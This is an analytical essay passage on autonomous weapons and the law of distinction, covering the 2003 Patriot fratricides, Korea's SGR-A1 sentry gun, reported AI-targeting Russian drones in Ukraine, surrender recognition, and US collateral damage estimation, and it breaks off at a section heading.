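The IFF check failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying with a broken transponder, but the aircrew could follow them only if they knew about the fault. The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought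 this might have made the codes harder to get. The missing equipment also left the battery's crew without a wider picture of the air traffic.

If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited, and the Army had trained them to fire early.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It blamed the misidentification on the transponder, as reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The board's explanation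 is better, because a crew that perfectly obeys a rule about anti-radiation missiles will still kill the wrong people if the software's label is wrong and the rule doesn't make them check it.

The shooting probably did not breach the law of war either. The rule of distinction protects civilians, and the Tornado's crew were combatants on the same side as the battery. An airliner in the same position would have been protected, but it could not have answered Mode 4 because civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes. A missing reply is therefore weaker evidence of an enemy wherever civilians are flying, and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target would require the battery's users to check more than whether an aircraft replies.

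### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they got it by keeping batteries in automatic mode but their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, heading back to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot missile hit one and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of how it happened differ.

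According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a type that steers itself into its target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and it homed in on the F/A-18.

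The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different version, from Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery detected the jet and also took it for a missile, heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the operators could have confused a plane with a much faster missile.

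The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire and whether the radar was tracking a real object. Defense Science Board (2005), the public summary of a classified review by Pentagon advisers, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in these incidents, but it confirms that one of the two aircraft was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

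If Hawley is right, the standby order removed the crew's veto while appearing to strengthen it. In automatic mode with the launchers ready, the crew could stop a shot by objecting. With the launchers on standby, a command that sounded like preparation became the decision to fire. If Central Command is right, people did decide to fire, but the reports they took as confirmation may not have been independent. Two batteries that use the same kind of radar and the same criteria can easily make the same mistake, so the second report should have raised their confidence less than it did.

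### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot defended. Batteries engaged all nine, hitting eight and probably the ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Patriot engaged eleven targets in the war, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of its engagements were against its own side. The share was this high even though the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one in 20,000 coalition sorties, which would be an impressive error rate for almost any classifier. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

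The Defense Science Board noted that there were about 60 batteries, so the number of times a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Even a very small chance of error each time could produce a shootdown. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same number of flights, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2 percent of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft, even if the software were identical. How much a crew should trust a "hostile" label depends on how many enemies and friends are in the sky, and neither the radar nor the software can measure that from a single track.

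The Defense Science Board therefore criticised both the system's parts and the way the Army used it. A largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but not a war with few missiles and many aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for better sharing of information between air-defence systems, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to Mode 4. Exercises had shown for years that Mode 4 worked badly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

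The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, also recommended some simpler measures. Every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and engineers should make the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. These changes would make the proxy more reliable without changing Patriot.

The quickest change was a new rule of engagement. Hawley reports that after the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to stop.

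### Why the crews believed the screen

In theory, an operator could have stopped each shootdown. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, helps explain why nobody did. The RAF inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

Hawley had warned the Army about this in an unpublished paper in 1992. An officer on the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. In early 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate what he called "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Vane also asked how anyone could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom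 followed by one minute of panic.

Switching to semi-automatic mode does not solve this. Kahn and colleagues note that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A veto protects people only if whoever holds it has information the software lacks and enough time to use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and apart from the missing IFF reply, nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from Patriot's own screen.

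Relying more on people can also go wrong. The US Navy's Aegis system has similar automatic modes, but the Navy trains its crews to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending and took it for a military jet. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that an organisation that prefers human judgment still risks such mistakes, especially when people are under extreme stress.

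Patriot is still in service with the United States and many of its allies. The Defense Science Board had expected it to become part of a newer system by about 2015, but the United States decided not to buy that system. After the war the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught operators how to question the software's classifications. By 2017, though, Hawley reported that courses were not much longer and that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in operational tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches.

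### A sentry gun in the demilitarised zone

The South Korean company Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1, a machine gun on a fixed mount, in 2006. The gun used proxies for "enemy soldier", as Patriot does for "enemy missile". Lin and colleagues would count it as a robot, because their definition includes a fixed sentry with a swivelling turret.

The company designed the gun to guard the border with North Korea. It had cameras for day and night, a laser rangefinder and software meant to tell people from animals and other moving objects. When someone approached, the gun could demand a password through a loudspeaker and check the spoken answer. If the answer was wrong, the possible responses included an alarm, rubber bullets and live fire. According to early descriptions, the gun could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

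None of this equipment could tell a North Korean soldier from anybody else, so the designers relied on the setting. The two sides created the demilitarised zone, a strip about four kilometres wide, in the armistice of 1953, and nobody may enter it without permission. The designers presumed that anyone who came across it was an enemy, which reduced the legal question of distinction to detecting a person in a particular place who did not know the password.

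Accounts conflict on whether the gun could fire by itself. Early press reports described an automatic mode, although a Samsung engineer said a person ought to make the final decision. When South Korea tested the guns on the border in 2010, Samsung said they could detect intruders automatically but not fire at them automatically. Both accounts could be accurate if the army bought a version without the automatic mode or disabled it. Nobody could tell by looking at the gun whether the mode was available, and a later software change could restore it.

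The presumption is the opposite of the one in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Both Koreas have joined the protocol. South Korea could answer that there is no real doubt in such a closed area. That would be a fair argument if only soldiers entered the zone, but civilians do too.

Not everyone in the Korean Demilitarized Zone is an attacker. South Korean farmers live in Daeseong-dong, a village inside the southern half of the zone. The army can place its sentry guns away from the village, but it cannot place them to avoid defectors, who choose their own route. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. In November 2017 another ran across at Panmunjom, the site of the armistice talks, while North Korean soldiers shot at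 him, and South Korean soldiers dragged him to safety. In November 2020 a North Korean civilian climbed the fences near the east coast, and soldiers found him the next day.

The civilian was never a lawful target. The two soldiers were combatants, so the presumption was correct about their status, but in wartime they would have become hors de combat once they clearly showed they were surrendering. A gun that recognised raised arms might not have fired on them if they had raised their arms in view of its cameras, which a man running from gunfire or crawling under a fence at night may not do.

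The password has the same weakness as IFF. A correct answer is good evidence that someone is friendly, but a wrong answer or none is much weaker evidence that he is an enemy. The Tornado failed to answer because its transponder was faulty, and a defector would fail because nobody in North Korea could have given him the password. The challenge is still worth making, but only if the next step depends on what he then does, because it gives him a chance to stop and surrender.

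The presumption also became less accurate over time. In January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos crossed the zone on their way to kill the South Korean president, and armed raids were common in those years. A sentry who took an unknown figure coming south for an infiltrator would often have been right. In recent decades, many of the known crossings have been by defectors. If a gun detects and fires on everyone who crosses, and nine in ten of them are infiltrators, then one in ten of the people it shoots came to surrender or escape. With the same cameras and the same rule, that share rises to nine in ten if the proportions reverse.

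A proxy rule is therefore lawful only to the extent that the proxy matches the legal category where and when the rule is used. Planners have to know who else might be there and keep checking whether that has changed, because the gun's own sensors can't supply this information and a single certification at the factory can't guarantee the match. The criteria the Patriot battery applied to the Tornado failed in much the same way. They described anti-radiation missiles in general, but the battery was facing Iraq, and friendly aircraft were descending towards a nearby base that night.

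The armistice makes the Korean presumption even harder to defend. Targeting on a quiet border is usually based on conduct, and walking across a field is not a hostile act. It may be part of one if the person is carrying explosives towards a guard post, but then the explosives and the approach to the post would make it hostile.

The gun is much easier to justify as an alarm. It can watch an empty fence all night without getting tired, and a soldier can speak to whoever appears. A person on foot needs more than ten minutes to cover a kilometre, so the soldier may have much longer to decide than the one minute a Patriot crew has. The gun can also let a stranger come close, because no soldier is standing beside it. The soldier would still need training to handle the long boredom and sudden panic that Vane describes, because after hundreds of quiet nights he may believe a screen that labels a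 man an intruder.

Samsung sold Techwin to the Hanwha group in 2015. South Korea has said little in public about how many of the guns it installed or whether any are still in use.

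## Drones and ground robots in Ukraine, and the problem of telling who may be attacked

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front line. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported that regional officials at first counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

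In August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike. Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and forensic investigators said that people had sent the drone to the petrol station, but that software on board had picked the final target. The drone was searching for its target in a city, whereas the Korean sentry gun guards a strip of land that hardly anyone may enter.

### What people chose and what the software chose

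The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that nobody was steering it. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones recovered in the area had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. They also contained a Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which kinds of object the developers had trained it to recognise and attack.

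On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and as it approached, the software searched for something it recognised, probably propane tanks. Both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, when the drone locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. In Zaporizhzhia, the software itself reportedly selected the target at the location the operator had chosen.

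Some of this remains unproven. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, observed that a drone without antennas could have been following a preset route, so the missing antennas don't prove that it chose its own target. The code is better evidence, but it shows what the software could recognise, not what it had selected when the drone hit the wall. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own. The rest of the technical analysis comes from Ukrainians, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* noted that Russia had not publicly acknowledged the incident.

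Other reports make the Ukrainian account plausible. Meduza reported that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, and UNIAN's *Плохой знак* reported that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had attacked a Ukrainian site. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* described a recovered Molniya that carried a different computer, a FlyCore board, but also flew through preset waypoints and then searched for a target. In Lenta.ru's *Военный эксперт раскрыл подробности о российских дронах-камикадзе с ИИ* (2026), the Russian military commentator Alexei Leonkov also credited AI with making the Molniya effective, though he was not describing this attack.

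Russia had been trying autonomous targeting on another drone, the V2U, since 2025. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian technicians had found no parts in the V2U through which an operator could control it, and the drones seemed to select targets independently and follow one another by painted markings. Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, later called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting, if the findings held up. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though those people may have been wounded rather than killed. Which case counts as the first also depends on which wreckage someone has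 examined.

If the reports are accurate, the three people in Zaporizhzhia died because the drone could not get round a building, not because it misidentified its target. Perfect recognition would not have made the attack lawful either. A petrol station that fuels army trucks may be a military objective, while one that serves only commuters is not, and a drone cannot tell them apart by recognising their propane tanks. The people who sent the drone had to decide before launch whether this station was a military objective, and to consider who would be near the pumps on a summer evening.

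Ukraine is testing such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said it had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report of a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which a manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

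An instruction to destroy everything removes the need to recognise combatants, as the presumption on the Korean border does. Distinguishing combatants from civilians therefore depends entirely on the choice of place. Most of Chasiv Yar's residents had fled by then, but some remained.

### How a drone recognises a target

The first stage of such a flight uses old technology. American Tomahawk cruise missiles compared the ground below with stored pictures in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons. A computer the size of a credit card can now do this, and similar hardware can keep a drone pointed at a moving object that an operator has marked. Finding and classifying objects without an operator takes more computing power, which a module like the Jetson Orin can provide.

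Developers train the software on thousands of pictures with labels such as "military truck" or "person", to take two examples from International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. In flight, a typical system of this kind works on one camera frame at a time. It draws a box around anything that resembles one of its classes and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. It discards boxes that score below a threshold, follows the others from frame to frame, and steers towards the one that ranks highest. In simplified form:

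*Attack x if x looks like a listed class, its score is at least the threshold, and x is inside the search area.*

This rule is the weapon's target profile. The score measures how closely the image resembles the training pictures. It is often a poor estimate of how likely the label is to be right, and it doesn't measure whether attacking the object is lawful. Arkin's ethical governor, which had a certainty threshold for each class of target, would have depended on a similar score.

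A model can also perform worse in conditions its developers didn't prepare it for. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the Zaporizhzhia software was trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Real objects can be obscured by smoke, snow or netting. Tom's Hardware reported that defenders in the city have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to keep the software from recognising them. The law of war allows such tricks, but a drone that no longer recognises the tanks may pick the next object on its list.

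The lists seem to be getting longer. In Новини.LIVE's *Российские дроны с ИИ самостоятельно находят цели*, Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said that operators could tell a Russian drone to find a railway line, follow it to a train and hit the locomotive. He said a drone could also identify a warehouse from its appearance and the lorries parked beside it, and detect gatherings of people and vehicles. He estimated that there were dozens of Molniya attacks using such technology around Zaporizhzhia each day.

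*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, contrasts newer weapons with older defensive ones, which have fixed, simple target profiles, such as a shell or missile in the sky. Operators of the older weapons can more easily understand what will set them off. A camera can detect "a gathering of people" fairly easily, but the gathering could be a platoon, a funeral or a queue for water, and an operator who has sent the drone 20 kilometres away will not know which it has found.

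### What a camera cannot show

Suppose the software labels every object correctly, and reports an adult carrying a rifle. The adult may still be someone whom the law protects.

An armed man seen from a drone may be an army medic. The Geneva Conventions allow medical personnel to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and they keep their protection as long as they do not use those weapons to harm the enemy. A red cross on an armband may be invisible from above, and a medic who thinks it attracts fire may have covered it. His protection comes from his job, not the emblem, so covering it makes him harder to recognise but does not make him a lawful target.

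A man who appears armed when seen from a drone may be a civilian. Hunters, policemen and night watchmen carry guns, and so may a villager who is afraid of looters. Holding a weapon does not by itself mean they are taking a direct part in hostilities. From a few hundred metres up, a spade over the shoulder can also look a lot like a rifle.

Software can also mistake a soldier for a civilian. A soldier washing at a well in a T-shirt is a combatant whom the enemy may attack, but software trained on uniforms will miss him and may flag a pensioner gardening in an old camouflage jacket. In Ukraine, recognising someone as a soldier doesn't establish which side he is on. Both armies began the war with much the same Soviet-designed equipment. Soldiers have worn coloured tape to tell one another apart, but mud can hide the tape and anyone can buy it.

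A human soldier who catches only a glimpse of someone has the same difficulty. But he usually has other information. He may know that the medics use a certain track, that the watchman does his round at nine, or that his own patrol is due back. Some of this could go into a machine's database, if somebody knew it and entered it in time. The rest has to come from watching what people do. Campaigners for a ban on weapons that target people doubt that any sensor profile can replace such knowledge.

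The difficulty is much smaller for some targets. A tank is a military objective nearly everywhere it is likely to appear in a war, so correctly identifying one nearly settles whether it may lawfully be attacked. Correctly identifying a target as a person does almost nothing to settle that question.

### When half of those flagged are civilians

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published a measured error rate for the recognition software in these weapons for 2025 or 2026. The International Business Times article reports developers' argument that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot, but cites no test to support it. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN suppose an error rate of 25 percent only to argue that, even if the algorithms were wrong that often, the number of cheap drones would make up for it.

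This reasoning is sound for an attacker who counts only hits, since he loses one drone when it mistakes a haystack for a tank. But if the drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, sending more drones does not make up for the error. A useful test would therefore report separately how often the software misses real targets and how often it flags people or objects it should leave alone. A hit rate gives neither figure, because it leaves out how the drone chose its target.

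Even a classifier that is accurate on both combatants and civilians can mark many civilians for attack if civilians far outnumber combatants in the area. Suppose a drone can see 1,000 people in a town, 50 of them combatants, and its classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each group. On average, it marks 47.5 of the 50 combatants for attack (0.95 × 50), along with 47.5 of the 950 civilians (0.05 × 950). Half of the people it marks are civilians, although its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate.

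The same classifier gives very different results elsewhere:

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

In the town with 50 combatants, the classifier would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time on both combatants and civilians to bring the civilian share of people flagged down to 5 percent. Its users could instead raise the threshold and miss more combatants. If a stricter setting flagged 60 percent of combatants and 1 percent of civilians, it would flag 30 combatants and 9.5 civilians, so roughly one in four of those flagged would still be a civilian.

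In theory, a second look helps more. If the drone attacked only people it had flagged twice, and the two results were independent, it would attack about 45 combatants and 2.4 civilians. But a civilian carrying a hunting rifle will still be carrying it on the second pass. Repetition removes errors caused by a blurred frame or a passing shadow, but not those caused by a protected person looking like a combatant, which the law of distinction makes the most likely kind.

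Defenders of such weapons can fairly answer that nobody has to use them in towns. In a trench line that civilians left long ago, even a mediocre classifier will rarely flag a civilian, because hardly any are there. The table supports this argument, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on the users' estimate of who is present. If they assume the conditions in the last row but face those in the second, civilians will make up 50 percent of those flagged instead of the expected 0.6 percent, and the drone's scores will not reveal the mistake.

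Even in an empty trench line, where everybody is a combatant, the classifier may flag soldiers who have stopped fighting.

### How soldiers surrender

An attacker must spare an enemy who "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender", as *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British weapons-law organisation Article 36, puts it. Additional Protocol I prescribes no gesture for this. Soldiers surrender by putting down their weapons, raising their hands or waving something white, although a white flag strictly means only that its bearer wants to talk. Running away is not surrender, and an army may attack retreating troops. An attacker doesn't have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire, but he may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. This rule makes the reported instructions for the 2024 test troubling even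 if every person in the area was a Russian soldier, because drones that destroy everything they meet cannot spare someone who is trying to surrender.

Sparrow (2015) argued in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that surrender is hard for robots to recognise. The title alludes to the film *RoboCop* (1987), in which a police robot orders a man to drop his gun, goes on counting down after he has dropped it, and shoots him. That robot missed something fairly obvious, whereas a drone at night or above trees may not detect a man's hands at all and then has to infer what he means from the movements it can detect.

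The second task is harder because surrender is a message from one person to another. A soldier may raise his arms to give up, to signal to a friend or to shield his head. If he lies still, he may be surrendering, unconscious or waiting for the drone to leave. People resolve such ambiguities by considering what they would do in his place, and by shouting at him and seeing how he reacts. A classifier can match the pose without understanding the intention behind it, but the law protects a soldier because he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

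One possible solution is for the two sides to agree on a surrender signal that machines can read, such as a pose, a coloured panel or a radio beacon. Ukraine already does something similar with drones flown by human operators. Since late 2022, its "I Want to Live" project has instructed Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. They arrange a place, show themselves with raised hands when the drone arrives, and follow it to Ukrainian positions. A machine could detect a known gesture in a known place far more easily than it could interpret the unplanned behaviour of a frightened soldier.

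But an agreed signal protects only those who know about it and can make it. A badly wounded soldier may be unable to lift his arms, and an army that wants its men to keep fighting will not hand out surrender beacons. The law protects every clear expression of surrender, so a special signal can only be an additional way of surrendering to a machine. An attacker could not lawfully ignore a man waving his shirt just because he had not used the agreed signal.

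Another option is for the machine to hold fire whenever a person might be surrendering. A ground robot or a hovering quadcopter can do this for a while, though a person could fool it by pretending to surrender. The Molniya, a one-way drone with fixed wings, has to keep moving, and when its battery runs out it will come down with its explosives wherever it is. To hold fire, such a drone would need a safe place to crash or a fuse that disarms itself. Some of the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia came down without exploding, but the reports attribute this to malfunction rather than design.

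Soldiers also pretend to surrender. Killing an enemy by this trick is perfidy, a war crime. A soldier who raises his hands and then reaches for a grenade loses his protection from attack at once, but the next soldier to raise his hands is still protected. If engineers responded to a few such ambushes by making the software less likely to treat raised hands as surrender, they would endanger soldiers who were really surrendering because of what others had done. When no troops are close behind the machine, occasionally mistaking a false surrender for a real one is an acceptable risk.

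*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) offers a broader defence of autonomous weapons against the objection that they cannot tell fighters from civilians or from soldiers who are trying to surrender. It grants that the weapons have "very real limitations" but presents them as a further step towards less brutal warfare. The comparison with older weapons has some force, since an artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either, and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. An autonomous drone that spared even half of the soldiers who raised their hands would be better in that respect if it replaced shells, but worse if it replaced operator-controlled drones.

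### Surrenders to machines, and who was watching

Soldiers have been surrendering to machines since 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer drone during the Gulf War. The Pioneer was unarmed, but the US Navy used it to direct the fire of its battleships, and the troops had learned that shells tended to follow it. The drone could not recognise what they were doing. Its operators saw them on a screen aboard ship and asked their superiors what to do.

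In May 2023 a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, gestured to a Ukrainian drone above his trench near Bakhmut that he wanted to live. The unit operating the drone had been trying to kill him a few minutes earlier. The operators discussed his gestures with their commander and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, which he did, under fire from his own side. He had improvised the gestures rather than using a preset signal, and the people watching by video link understood them.

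In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region using flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives, but no infantry. By the brigade's account, the surviving Russians signalled surrender when another robot approached, and a drone led them to the Ukrainian lines. Operators controlled the machines and watched the video throughout. A video that circulated in January 2026 shows Russian soldiers surrendering to a remotely operated Ukrainian ground robot armed with a machine gun.

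In all four cases, the men surrendered to a person through a machine. The cases are good evidence that an operator can use a robot to accept a surrender without risking a soldier's life, and that raised hands are often visible through a drone's camera. They don't show whether software would have recognised the surrenders, because nobody relied on it to do so. The surrendering soldiers could not have known whether anyone was watching, and a soldier who has heard that drones accept surrenders may step out of cover with his hands up in front of one that has no operator and no antenna.

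### Between release and impact

Sparrow thought that an autonomous weapon unable to recognise surrender could still be ethical if its targets had only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. He expected weapons that operate for long periods, or with a high degree of autonomy, to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. This makes artillery a less helpful precedent for drones than it first appears. A shell may be in the air for 30 seconds, which gives the men beneath it little opportunity to surrender. A drone that covers 20 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for 12 minutes, and one that patrols an area may be there for an hour.

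The attack can become unlawful during that time without any change in the drone. A soldier can be wounded or surrender, an army can move out of a warehouse, and a family can stop at a petrol station. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each minute that the attack becomes unlawful. The chance over *t* minutes is then 1 − 0.99*ᵗ*, or about 0.5 percent for the shell, 11 percent for the 12-minute flight and 45 percent for the hour's patrol. The 1 percent is invented, and the real figure would be far higher at a petrol station than at a gun position in a forest.

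An autonomous drone has an advantage over an artillery shell because its camera still works in the last second before impact, when a gunner can no longer change where a shell will land. The drone's information can be much more recent than that of the person who sent it. But the camera helps only with changes that the software can recognise. Software with a profile only for propane tanks can confirm that the tanks are still there, but it will not detect a car that has just stopped beside them. To make proper use of these last images, the drone would also need profiles for reasons not to attack, such as people nearby or raised hands, and an instruction to turn away when it found one.

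With a radio link, a person can notice the change and cancel an attack that has become unlawful, as the law requires. An operator who sees the car stop can steer the drone into a field. If the drone has no antenna, he cannot call it back, even if a colleague phones to say that the station is full of people. He has to make up for this before launch by choosing a shorter flight, a smaller search area or a target that civilians are unlikely to approach.

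Russia had a military reason to leave the antennas out. Ukrainian jammers cut the links between drones and their operators, and many Ukrainian detectors work by picking up the same signals. A drone that neither sends nor receives gets past both. Its makers could keep some operator control, for instance by adding a receiver for a single recall code, but a jammer could block that too. They would then have to decide whether a drone that loses contact should attack or abort. If it aborts, the enemy can stop it by switching on a jammer, so a commander who expects jamming on every flight would prefer that it attack.

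## Collateral damage limits and the attempt to put a number on acceptable civilian deaths

If users cannot recall a drone after launch, they have to decide beforehand how much civilian harm they will accept. The rule of proportionality, which bans attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, gives no figure they can program into the drone. Although it is the targeting rule least like a computer program, armed forces have assigned numbers to parts of it for more than twenty years, mostly to control air strikes by human crews.

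### From a target to a casualty estimate

The most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version. The method starts from five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
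3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to approve the attack?

To check whether a strike could damage civilian buildings, an analyst looks up the weapon's collateral effects radius. This is the distance at which the warhead is still dangerous, plus an allowance for the weapon missing its aimpoint and for errors in the target's coordinates. The analyst draws this distance around the target on an aerial image and looks for homes, schools and other civilian buildings inside the line. If the image is more than 90 days old, the commander has to be told of the added risk.

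The analysis has up to five levels. At the first level, the analyst uses one large radius that covers nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If nothing civilian is within it, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst tries guided weapons in general, then one particular warhead, and then the same warhead with a delayed fuse, so that it explodes underground or inside the target. The radius usually shrinks at each level, but the aircrew has less freedom in how to attack.

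A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

If civilian buildings are still inside the circle after the fourth level, the analyst estimates how many people the attack will hurt. The fifth level is also compulsory for some targets, including any building that has both military and civilian uses. For each building affected, the formula is:

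*Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The number of people comes from a table for the region, with separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to be hurt, and it can only be 0.25 or 1.

Suppose the target is a small headquarters next to a two-storey house measuring 40 feet by 30. The house has 2,400 square feet of floor, and half of that, 1,200 square feet, is inside the circle. The regional table (with figures invented for this example) lists eight people per 1,000 square feet at night and three by day. If only the outer half of the circle touches the house, the factor is 0.25. The estimate for a night attack is 1.2 × 8 × 0.25 = 2.4, which the analyst rounds up to 3. The daytime estimate is 0.9, rounded up to 1.

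Moving the aimpoint only a few feet can put a corner of the house inside the inner half of the circle, which raises the factor to 1 and the night estimate to 10. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts never to present such an estimate as a precise casualty count.

The method leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition, as well as passing cars and pedestrians unless somebody can predict them. It also assumes that the weapon works properly. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The formula cannot account for this error, because it counts only the people around the target and assumes that the target itself has been identified correctly.

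Analysts do not have to use the method for machine guns, tank cannon and other weapons that fire directly at a target on the ground. An armed ground robot could therefore be entirely exempt, although its users would still have to follow the rule of proportionality.

### The casualty cut-off

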